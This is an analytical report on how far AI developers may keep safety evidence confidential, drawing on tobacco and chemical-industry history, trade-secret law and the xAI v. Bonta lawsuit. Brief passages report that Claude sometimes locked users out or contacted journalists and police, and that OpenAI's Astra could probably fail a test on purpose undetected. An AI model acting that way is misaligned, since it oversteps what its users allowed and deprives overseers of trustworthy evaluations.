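Critics object that almost anything can count as an information hazard. Bostrom's definition requires only that true information might cause harm, and he set aside how serious the harm is and how it compares with the benefits. His list includes "intellectual property hazard" and "embarrassment hazard", which covers damage to a company's reputation. A developer that hid a humiliating test result could therefore accurately claim to have avoided an information hazard. Bostrom himself cautions that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

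Defenders can reply that a rule for publication can use a narrower definition. McCaslin and colleagues give examples such as detailed information on how to acquire a chemical or biological weapon, on how to carry out critical parts of an attack, or on specific pathogens when the facts are not widely known. A transcript that gives a novice step-by-step instructions for a difficult procedure clearly fits these examples, but a report that a filter failed in 12 of 300 attempts does not.

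The Forum admits that experts disagree about its categories, for example about the techniques testers use to draw out a model's full ability. These matter to readers because a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try very hard. Many experts wanted developers to publish the techniques, but there was not enough agreement to put them in the public tier. The Forum suggests that developers might publish the number of hours spent or the general kind of technique, which would at least expose a half-hearted test and would give an attacker very little.

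### What defenders lose

Secrecy also keeps information from people who could use it to prevent harm. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that developers can improve their own safeguards when they learn how a rival's failed. Bostrom concedes that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. He also cites Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that a country that gave up secrecy in peacetime would end up militarily stronger.

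The usual reply is that a developer can warn defenders privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) describes an agreement to do so, which the Forum's members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, for instance to repair a safeguard or design a test. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, though it gives no examples. In a separate progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum says it hopes to use the channel for material too hazardous to publish.

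This answers the objection for the six companies in the pilot (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), but does much less for anyone else. In May 2026, the Forum was still working to bring in other developers and exploring how to share information with governments. A company that makes synthetic DNA to order could act on a warning about a suspicious kind of order without seeing the transcript behind it, but the agreement gives it no right to receive such warnings.

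## The case that confidentiality is claimed too often

Critics say AI developers withhold far more than commercial secrecy and public safety justify. Outsiders can rarely check this claim, so the critics rely heavily on examples from older industries, where courts and government reviewers eventually read the withheld files.

### Four ways to manage bad news

In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall (2025) draw on the history of tobacco, drug and chemical companies to describe four practices that can keep evidence of risk from people who need it. They argue that AI developers may have incentives to adopt these practices, which does not mean that developers already use all four.

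Information generation means influencing what research gets done and how. In 1954, the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them to fund science rather than avoid it, so that they could cast doubt on the link between smoking and disease. A company can also leave research undone. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), a report by the auditing arm of Congress, describes a chemical that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had left uncontrolled because it expected little exposure. In 1991, another manufacturer submitted test results showing that the chemical's vapour pressure was 100 times higher than EPA had predicted. This meant people could inhale considerably more of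 it, and EPA proposed controls.

Information visibility means controlling who sees the results inside and outside the company, including through redaction. Tobacco companies did much of their research with the explicit intention of never publishing it, according to *A framework for developing an evidence-based, comprehensive tobacco control program*, and much of the evidence that second-hand smoke is toxic was in their internal files. Drug companies' files have also been hard to see. *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research* found 20 articles based on these companies' internal documents. The companies had given researchers the documents for two of the articles, and the documents for the other 18 had come out through lawsuits.

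A company can also influence how far people trust the evidence. *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens* describes how tobacco companies recruited scientists to produce data that played down tobacco's harm, and placed favourable articles in prestigious journals. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that the companies also ran an international programme of scientific consultants to shape opinion on second-hand smoke.

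The last practice, information acknowledgment, consists of avoiding or limiting any recognition that a risk exists. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, cigarette executives met in December 1953 to discuss the threat of regulation and decided to call for more evidence instead of disputing the findings directly. *INDRA* (2026), a paper about a tool for searching industry archives, mentions the coaching of witnesses and seminars on "caution in writing" that tobacco lawyers organised. The lawyers encouraged this caution while the companies' files were still secret, which counts against the warning by defenders of secrecy that forced publication would discourage employees from writing down their concerns.

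Rules about redaction can deal only with visibility. They do nothing about a test that nobody ran or an objection that nobody wrote down.

### What the tobacco companies knew

In 1939, the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper linking smoking to lung cancer, and in 1950 an article in a leading American medical journal confirmed the link. The basic danger was public before the industry organised its response, but the companies hid how much of the danger they privately accepted. In 1963, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994, the company's chief executive told Congress under oath that he believed nicotine was not addictive.

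The secrecy ended in 1998, when two legal settlements forced the leading companies to open their internal files. *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* gives an estimate of 40 million pages. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* gives a later figure of over 47 million and warns that the companies had a history of destroying documents, so this record is incomplete. One of the settlements also dissolved three of the industry's research bodies, including the committee that Hill helped found. In 2006, a federal court barred the American companies from re-creating them.

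*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes from this history that governments should make companies disclose their internal risk assessments. It adds that disclosure is not enough, because the tobacco companies confused the public even about evidence that anyone could read.

AI developers have more control over the evidence about their products than tobacco companies had. Doctors could count lung cancers among smokers without the industry's help, but nobody outside a developer can test an unreleased model without its permission. The comparison is still too harsh on AI developers in one respect, because tobacco companies knew that their product was killing customers in large numbers, and no evidence has come out that an AI developer knew of anything comparable.

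### Confidentiality claims for chemicals

The chemical industry is a better test of how often confidentiality claims are justified, because a government agency has checked thousands of them. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies to notify EPA before they make a new chemical. Companies may mark information in the notice as confidential, and EPA must then keep it from the public and state governments.

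Companies claimed confidentiality more and more often. *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) summarises a 1992 study of these claims, which consultants at Hampshire Research Associates did for EPA. Denison wrote the summary for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group that wanted fewer secrets. The share of new-chemical notices that claimed the chemical's identity as confidential rose from about 70% in 1979–82 to 92% by 1990. Companies must also notify EPA when they learn of a substantial risk from a chemical. The share of those notices containing confidentiality claims rose from 15–18% in 1983–85 to 48% in 1990.

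EPA began checking confidentiality claims in August 1990, and within about two years companies had amended or withdrawn more than 600 of them. Its later checks differed greatly in scale. The 2005 figures come from GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) and the latest from EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*.

| Period | What EPA examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 1990 to May 1991 | 351 health and safety studies | EPA challenged the claims in 77 (22%), and the companies amended all 77 |
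| Around 2005 | About 14 claims a year, chosen because they looked both doubtful and important | Companies withdrew nearly all of them |
| June 2016 to April 2025 | 10,693 cases that reached a final decision | EPA approved 61% in full, denied 28% in full and split the remaining 11% |

Some of the early claims were absurd. One company sent EPA a draft study of workers' long-term exposure to chemicals and claimed its name, the union's name, the plant sites and the chemicals as confidential, although it had already given the study to the union. Another company hid its name and the chemical's because the health effect in its study was "highly unusual", and it wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern" until it had done more research. The consultants concluded that companies seemed to be using confidentiality to avoid embarrassment.

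EPA chose which claims to challenge, so its near-perfect record in those challenges is weak evidence about the claims it left alone. In 2005, EPA had no data on how many claims were invalid overall. A company may also have dropped a valid claim because defending it was not worth the lawyers' fees. All 12 industry commentators doubted the Hampshire study, arguing that companies supplied the information so that EPA could regulate chemicals, not inform the public. That is a fair point about the purpose of the law, but it doesn't explain why a company would claim confidentiality for a fact that was already published.

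The figures since 2016 are the most useful because EPA no longer reviews only claims it finds suspicious. That year, the *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* required EPA to review, within 90 days, claims about a chemical's identity once the chemical is on the market and at least a quarter of most other claims. Over-claiming was common, although most of the claims EPA decided passed. EPA found fault with 39% of these cases, but its totals don't separate claims that failed on their merits from claims that lacked the right paperwork. Another 17,364 cases were still waiting for a decision.

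The new law was also slow to have any effect. Schwarz and Denison (2018) requested the public files on about 70 new chemicals and found that, 20 months after the law passed, EPA was still not making companies justify their confidentiality claims properly. Denison later complained that the agency took three and a half years to present its first decisions.

Confidentiality claims kept information from officials who had practical uses for it. When Illinois regulators gained access to confidential toxicity data in a joint study with the EPA and chemical companies, they found it useful for deciding which substances emergency crews should know about.

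### Secret software in criminal trials

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler makes a related argument about courts in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018). Police, prosecutors and parole boards use commercial software to match DNA and predict who will reoffend, and its makers often refuse to show defendants how it works. Wexler has written about Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was denied parole after a program called COMPAS rated him high risk. He found a mistake in one of the answers behind his score but couldn't show how much it mattered, because the company kept the weight of each answer secret.

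Wexler argues that criminal courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege, which lets a company withhold relevant evidence from a defendant. Trade-secret law exists mainly to stop competitors from taking a company's ideas, and a defendant is rarely a competitor. If the company fears a leak, a judge can issue a protective order, which lets the defence's lawyers and experts read the material but forbids them to pass it on or use it outside the case. Withholding the evidence altogether therefore gives the company more protection than its commercial interests require.

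In 2016, a federal judge ordered the disclosure of the source code for a DNA program written by New York City's crime laboratory. The defence's expert read the code and found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations in ways its users might not notice. The laboratory defended the program's accuracy.

Wexler's argument applies only partly to AI. A defendant facing prison has rights that the reader of a system card lacks, and a protective order gives a few people access to evidence without making it public. The argument still supports showing withheld evidence to external reviewers, and it makes fear of competitors a poor reason to refuse them access.

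### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused, and said that his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

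Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms bound both sides.

A non-disparagement agreement covers criticism, even when the critic relies only on public facts. OpenAI's employees had also signed ordinary confidentiality agreements, which covered secrets. A former employee who wrote that OpenAI's published safety tests were too short could have broken the non-disparagement agreement without giving anything away to a competitor or a terrorist, so neither trade secrets nor information hazards could justify that restriction.

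In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about the risks of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, but have only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. They also wrote that whistleblower laws didn't help much because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

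The letter asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to let staff criticise the company openly as long as they protected trade secrets. It also asked companies not to punish employees who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. The last request is the most contentious, because it leaves one employee to judge whether the other channels have failed and whether the information is safe to publish, and Bostrom and colleagues' unilateralist's curse applies directly to such decisions. The letter partly addressed this worry by saying that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one existed.

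### Safety research that stays inside

Critics also say that developers do a large share of all AI safety research but publish too little of it. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* argues that the companies have become less and less open about their results, so outsiders know little about any risks the companies may have found.

The evidence is mostly anecdotal. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from people who have worked at the three best-known developers. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mainly on practical risks such as biological weapons and self-harm, and that most of their work went unpublished. His former colleagues disagree about the reasons. Steven Adler recalled resistance to research that drew attention to extreme risks. Leo Gao, who was still at the company, thought it published most such research,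 but added that colleagues might find his kind of work harder to publish. A former policy researcher said papers about a problem were much harder to publish if they didn't also offer a solution.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025, in an article the essay cites, that managers at Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had grown wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, said their company leaned towards publishing even when it hurt commercially.

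According to the essay, ordinary reasons probably explain most unpublished safety work. Writing up research takes time, and much useful work is too routine for a paper. But some motives would be hard to defend. For example, a developer that discovers an effective safeguard but decides it is too expensive to use may not want anyone to know it exists. The essay also cites interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues in the self-driving car industry, where companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

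### Why over-claiming pays

Critics argue that companies have an incentive to claim confidentiality too often, whatever their motives. Suppose a company expects an embarrassing passage to cost it $2 million in sales. Marking the passage confidential costs almost nothing, and there is a 2% chance that a regulator will check the claim. If the regulator checks, the company withdraws the claim and is no worse off than if it had published at the start. It therefore pays to claim confidentiality unless the regulator checks every claim.

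With a 2% chance of a check, a fine for false claims would have to exceed $98 million to make honesty cheaper. Any fine above $6 million is enough if the regulator checks a quarter of all claims.

Chemical companies faced no penalty for a false claim under the 1976 act, but EPA staff could face criminal penalties for wrongly releasing information marked confidential, even if it didn't qualify for protection. The Hampshire consultants compared this with a 1986 law under which factories report their toxic emissions. That law required a company to justify each claim when making it and to have a senior official sign, and a false claim could bring a penalty. In 1988, companies filed more than 70,000 forms under the 1986 law and made 23 trade-secret claims. Claims were rarer partly because that law let companies hide only a chemical's identity, but the consultants also found that companies were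 far more secretive about nearly identical data under the 1976 act.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that frontier developers, or evaluators they hire, do most of the checking. This has mostly put developers in the same position as the chemical companies under the older law. Even honest employees will claim confidentiality too often, because they may contribute to a disaster if they let a dangerous passage through but will probably never hear again about a harmless one they cut. Ezell and Bucknall's remedies therefore include protection for people who report risks and limits on confidentiality.

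Reputation, though, gives developers a reason to share more. A developer that publishes almost nothing may lose the trust of customers and of its own researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety. But this pressure depends on people finding out that a developer is withholding evidence, and OpenAI's exit agreements had made that less likely.

### Have AI developers behaved differently?

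Developers can reply, with good evidence, that the tobacco companies hid harm they knew about, while AI developers regularly publish embarrassing findings about their own products. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that when Claude had access to a computer's command line and saw its user doing something seriously wrong, it sometimes locked the user out or emailed journalists and the police. A reader of *On closed-door AI safety research* complained that the press then vilified Claude, although Anthropic had published the research itself. In 2026, OpenAI reported on the Hugging Face attack and admitted that Astra could probably fail a test on purpose without being detected.

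Other cases fit the reply less well. In 2025, Meta published no report on Llama 4, and Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 late. It is also unclear how much OpenAI has told regulators. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may at least partly explain this, so it isn't proof of concealment.

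AlgorithmWatch argues that AI executives have found a strategy quite unlike the tobacco industry's and that talk of existential risk serves them well. If so, publishing some alarming results hurts a company less than it seems to. A finding that a model can break into well-defended computers frightens the public, but it also shows customers and investors that the model is powerful. A finding that the company ignored a warning from its own staff has no such benefit. By this standard, the Astra admission is more impressive than a high score on a hacking test, because it concerns a weakness in OpenAI's own methods.

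The reply reasonably answers the comparison with tobacco, but it doesn't settle the one with chemicals. Few of the confidentiality claims that EPA rejected probably hid a known disaster. Companies made them because it was easy and usually nobody asked why, and a developer that is candid about its worst findings could still mark the rest confidential for the same reasons.

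## Whether safety results and procedures are legally trade secrets

A developer that voluntarily publishes a system card needs no legal ground for leaving something out. Whether the information is a trade secret starts to matter when someone else discloses it or a law requires its disclosure. If an employee sends test results to a newspaper, the developer can sue her under trade-secret law only if the results qualify, although she may also have broken her contract. If a law requires safety reports but exempts trade secrets, the exemption should cover only what qualifies. If a law requires publication without exempting trade secrets, the developer may argue that the state has taken its property without paying.

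### The legal test

Nearly every American state has adopted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a 1979 model law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, including methods, procedures and compilations, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have independent economic value because others who could profit from disclosing or using it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Uniform Act has almost the same conditions.

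The European Union's Directive 2016/943 sets a similar test with three conditions. The information must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally work with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

All of these laws let a rival discover a secret for itself. The U.S. Code excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from "improper means", and the directive expressly permits people to study and test a product on the market. A developer therefore can't claim theft of a trade secret if a competitor buys access to its model, asks it 500 questions and learns how well it performs. The competitor's defense is weaker if it opened its accounts under false names, because misrepresentation counts as improper means.

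Under the U.S. Code (2011), information had to be valuable because "the public" did not know it. In 2016, Congress replaced "the public" with people who can obtain economic value from the information, chiefly competitors. California's version of the Uniform Act still mentions the public as well. The preamble to the European directive counts information as commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the owner's business or financial interests. A developer could therefore more easily argue that an embarrassing test result is a trade secret in California or Europe than under the federal statute.

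### Six kinds of safety evidence

The table applies these conditions to six kinds of evidence. It assumes that the developer restricts access to its files and makes its staff promise confidentiality.

| Evidence | Is it secret? | Would a rival gain by knowing it? | Could outsiders learn it by testing the released model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad score on a weapons-related test | Until someone publishes it | Very little | Often, if the test is public and the model doesn't refuse |
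| Test procedure | Only the unpublished parts | Yes, if it beats the rival's own | No |
| Set of test questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training method | Usually, in its details | Yes, a great deal | Rarely |
| Description of safeguards | Partly | Yes | Partly, by seeing what the model blocks |
| Record of a failed safety measure | Usually | Yes for the cause, hardly at all for the failure rate | Sometimes the failure, seldom the cause |

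Training methods qualify most easily as trade secrets, since they are expensive to discover and easy to copy. Test questions are also strong candidates. A rival that obtained 300 carefully checked questions about laboratory work would save the cost of writing them, and could train a model on them and advertise its score.

Procedures vary more in whether they qualify as trade secrets. The legal scholar Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, imagines a new and highly efficient test that any competitor could reproduce once it knew the basic premise. The developer might have to redact the whole procedure to protect it. But much safety testing follows published designs, such as comparing volunteers who have the model with volunteers who have only web search, and using a published design doesn't make it secret.

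Descriptions of safeguards may only partly qualify as trade secrets. Users can learn a fair amount about a biology filter by sending it borderline questions and noting which ones it blocks. They can't easily learn which signals it uses or how engineers trained it, and a rival would pay for that information.

A bad score is the weakest candidate for trade secret protection. Suppose a model scores 70% on a virology test for which the developer had set a warning level of 40%. A competitor can't build anything with that score, even though the developer may badly want to hide it because customers could leave and regulators could start asking questions. Once the model is on sale, outsiders can often run a similar test, although refusals get in the way. For example, GPT-6 Astra refused some of OpenAI's laboratory questions, and a customer who got the same refusals would learn nothing about what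 the model knows.

The developer could reply that a score reveals how far its research has progressed. Hattingh thinks the fact that a company has achieved a particular capability could itself be a trade secret, if the company treats it as one and would lose its competitive advantage if others found out. That is plausible for an unreleased model but much less so for one that customers already use. The developer could also rely on the federal wording, which covers people who profit from *disclosing* information as well as from using it. A competitor's sales staff could profit from telling customers that the developer's model is dangerous.

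The Supreme Court addressed a similar point in a footnote to *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about pesticide data. It explained that a company loses the value of a trade secret when competitors use the published data to improve their own products. If the data instead reveal harmful side effects and sales fall, the loss comes from the product being worth less to customers, and it can't count as the taking of a trade secret. The Court was deciding when the government owes compensation, not interpreting today's federal definition, so the footnote doesn't settle what counts as a secret, but it is probably still the best guide to how an American court would treat a bad score.

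None of this prevents a developer from showing its evidence to external reviewers, because information stays legally secret if the people who see it have promised to keep it confidential.

### Knowledge of what does not work

Knowledge of failed approaches, which lawyers call negative know-how, can be a trade secret. The official commentary on the Uniform Act gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a certain process won't work, because the results could be of great value to a competitor. Hattingh lists "knowledge of what does not work" among the information inside AI companies that might qualify.

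Suppose a developer tries four ways of removing dangerous virology knowledge from a trained model and spends $2 million on each. Three fail because the model recovers the knowledge after a few hours of further training. A competitor that reads the laboratory notes can go straight to the fourth method and save $6 million. The notes therefore have the kind of value that trade secret law protects, even though three of the four methods failed.

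This gives developers their best legal argument for withholding records of failed safety measures, but it doesn't cover everything in them. A developer could publish that "three of the four methods we tried did not last" without naming the methods, which would save a competitor almost no work. A rival also couldn't learn what to avoid from a filter's failure rate. It might learn that from the reason for the failures. For example, if the filter couldn't read questions that users had pasted in as a spreadsheet, the rival could check its own filter for the same weakness.

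Negative know-how is also hard to police. Unlike a stolen formula, which may leave traces in a company's product, a skipped dead end leaves none. And people who change jobs can't forget which experiments failed. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined* (2021), a model jury instruction with notes on the case law, states that an employee's own skills and abilities are not trade secrets. Facts learned on the job can be, if they meet the definition. It isn't obvious whether a safety researcher who tells her new colleagues "don't bother with that method" is using her own skill or disclosing a trade secret.

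Whether information legally qualifies as a trade secret does not depend on what a rival would do with it. A record of a failed safeguard would still qualify if the failure had cost money to discover and the owner had kept the record secret, even if the record could help another company avoid an accident.

### When forced disclosure is a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, so a company may have a claim for compensation if a law makes it publish one.

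Monsanto had given the EPA data on its pesticides, including health and safety studies, to register them for sale. Between October 1972 and September 1978, companies could mark such data as trade secrets, and federal law required the agency to keep it confidential. Congress then allowed the EPA to publish much of this data. The Court held that publishing data submitted in those six years could be a taking, because Monsanto had relied on an explicit guarantee when it handed the data over. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted before October 1972, when there was no guarantee, or after the 1978 change, when it knew the EPA might publish the data. The justices left the law in place and told Monsanto to seek compensation afterwards, although Hattingh describes them as striking down part of it.

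The outcome therefore depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court interpreted such expectations more generously for companies. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed officials to publish the lists if this could reduce risks to public health. Nobody had promised the companies secrecy, but the court found that they could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret. It struck down the Massachusetts law. One of the judges' concerns was that publishing the lists would make it much easier for competitors to copy the products.

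Courts usually decide whether a government action has taken someone's property by weighing three factors from a 1978 case about building over Grand Central Terminal: the economic damage to the owner, the nature and purpose of the government's action, and the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations. They skip this weighing if the government has simply appropriated the property, as when it builds a road across someone's land. Lawyers call this a per se taking. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no successful claim that a disclosure law was a per se taking of a trade secret.

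A law that required developers to publish failure rates and dangerous-capability scores would probably survive all three factors. Lost sales wouldn't count as damage to a trade secret if courts follow the *Monsanto* footnote. The public interest in knowing about mass-casualty risks is unusually strong. Developers have published results like these since at least 2023, so they would struggle to show that they invested in their models expecting all such results to stay secret. They could answer that they chose what to publish and never expected a government to choose for them. That argument would be stronger for a training method, which they have consistently kept secret.

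Developers' expectations of secrecy also change with the law. Hattingh worries that if early AI safety statutes exempt all trade secrets without qualification, developers can later claim they relied on the exemption. To avoid this, a legislature could state from the start that the exemption doesn't apply when the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk. It could also offer developers a benefit, such as protection from some lawsuits, in exchange for disclosure, since a company that accepts would have a weak claim that the disclosure was a taking.

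### xAI v. Bonta

A lawsuit over training data is testing these ideas on an AI company for the first time. California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems open to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of their training data online. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) lists the 12 topics that a summary must cover:

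- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a range if the dataset keeps changing, and their types
- whether the data include copyrighted or similar material, personal information, or aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or processing
- when the developer collected the data and first used them
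- whether the system uses synthetic data, which a computer has generated

The law covers models released since January 2022. It exempts certain security, aviation and national-defence systems but has no exemption for trade secrets. It sets no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that legislative staff expected the state to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

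xAI sued Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a limited summary that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. In January, it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it during the lawsuit. The company claimed that AB 2013 takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. It complained, for instance, that it couldn't tell whether a high-level summary meant 100 words or 100 pages.

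xAI made the property claim in full in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which claimed the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them as trade secrets. It gave the example of developers training models on legal documents. All of them would use the courts' own websites, but one that also thought of a less obvious source would have an advantage until its rivals read the summary and used that source too. To show that it had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets, xAI described confidentiality agreements, access limited by role and by time, security alerts and simulated break-ins. It argued that because it had started work in early 2023, months before the bill was introduced, it had every reason to expect the law to protect its secrets. It also relied on *Philip Morris*, in which the court wanted the state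 to show more than "a possible beneficial effect" before destroying valuable secrets.

xAI made another argument that could prove awkward for developers in a later case about safety evidence. It told the court that consumers learn little from a list of datasets and want to know how a model performs. Reports by developers or outside testers are "far more useful to consumers than raw data", according to xAI, which added that it publishes model cards for that reason. It also objected that AB 2013 doesn't make developers warn the public about dangers. A company that has argued this way will find it harder to claim that the public has no use for its test results.

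Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He agreed that xAI had standing to sue, because it had published only part of what the law might require and the state hadn't ruled out enforcement. But he found the property claim too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He did accept that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets", as quoted by Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026) in *Trade Secrets 2026*. But xAI had explained only why datasets in general might be valuable. It hadn't alleged that its own were unusual in source or size, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

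The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which governments may regulate more freely than other speech, and found it hard to believe that no consumer could use them. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win this claim, but an injunction requires that success be likely. He found the vagueness claim undeveloped and observed that xAI had used "dataset", a word it called unclear, throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

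The ruling on the property claim implies that a developer that wants to protect a safety test procedure will have to tell a judge what is special about it. Simply calling its testing methods proprietary won't be enough. The developer need not make the details public, because courts can accept them under seal. xAI itself pointed out that judges have issued protective orders for AI training data in other cases.

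In January, before the ruling, Hattingh doubted that a high-level summary would reveal any of xAI's trade secrets. A company can say that it filters its data without revealing a clever rule for doing so, and OpenAI and Anthropic had by then published summaries that are unlikely to contain a trade secret. He also lists reasons for the public to want the information, two of which directly concern safety. Knowing where training data came from helps outsiders judge whether the data included test questions, and whether somebody could have planted material in it to make the model misbehave. He concedes that the public has a less immediate interest in this information than in food ingredients, and that confidential reports to regulators might satisfy some of that interest.

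xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Its opening brief called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported in May. California replied in July that the summaries were "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Outside groups joined in on California's side. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label. Readers of *Philip Morris* may find the comparison unlucky, although the label in AB 2013 is a good deal vaguer than a list of what goes into each brand of cigarette.

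Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that they seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI found that the court had published no decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the case in his own court until the appeal is over, but developers still have to publish their summaries.

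The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, but the judges' reasoning could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI on free speech grounds could endanger laws that require safety disclosures, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. LawAI makes the same point. A ruling for xAI on property grounds would threaten those laws less, because they let developers withhold trade secrets and concern much graver risks than AB 2013 does.

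### Employees who report to officials

Under section 1833(b) of the 2016 federal act, nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same immunity covers secrets in court papers filed under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't can still sue an employee, but it can't recover legal fees or the extra damages the act allows for deliberate theft.

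Suppose an engineer reads in her company's system card that its biology filter blocked every dangerous request, but she has seen the log, which records 12 failures in 300 attempts. If she suspects that the card breaks a law against misleading statements, this section allows her to give the log to a state attorney general in confidence, even if it contains trade secrets, but not to a newspaper.

The immunity also wouldn't cover her if the company had told the truth and the filter was just bad, because it depends on a suspected violation. The *Right to Warn* letter criticised whistleblower laws in general for the same gap. The immunity covers reports to federal, state and local officials in the United States, so a report to the European AI Office wouldn't qualify. It protects her only against trade-secret claims. It doesn't stop the company from dismissing her, and it doesn't excuse her if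 she broke into files she had no permission to open.

European law is broader in this respect. The 2016 directive protects people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, even if they don't report it to officials. An engineer in Paris could argue that hiding a failed safeguard was wrongdoing even where no statute forbade it, though a court might disagree.

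### What courts have not decided

No court appears to have ruled on whether the results of an AI safety evaluation, or the procedure behind them, are trade secrets. The disputes that have reached judges are about other things, such as computer code and former employees in xAI's suit against OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit twice in 2026 because xAI hadn't adequately alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. The case therefore offers little guidance on what counts as a trade secret in AI.

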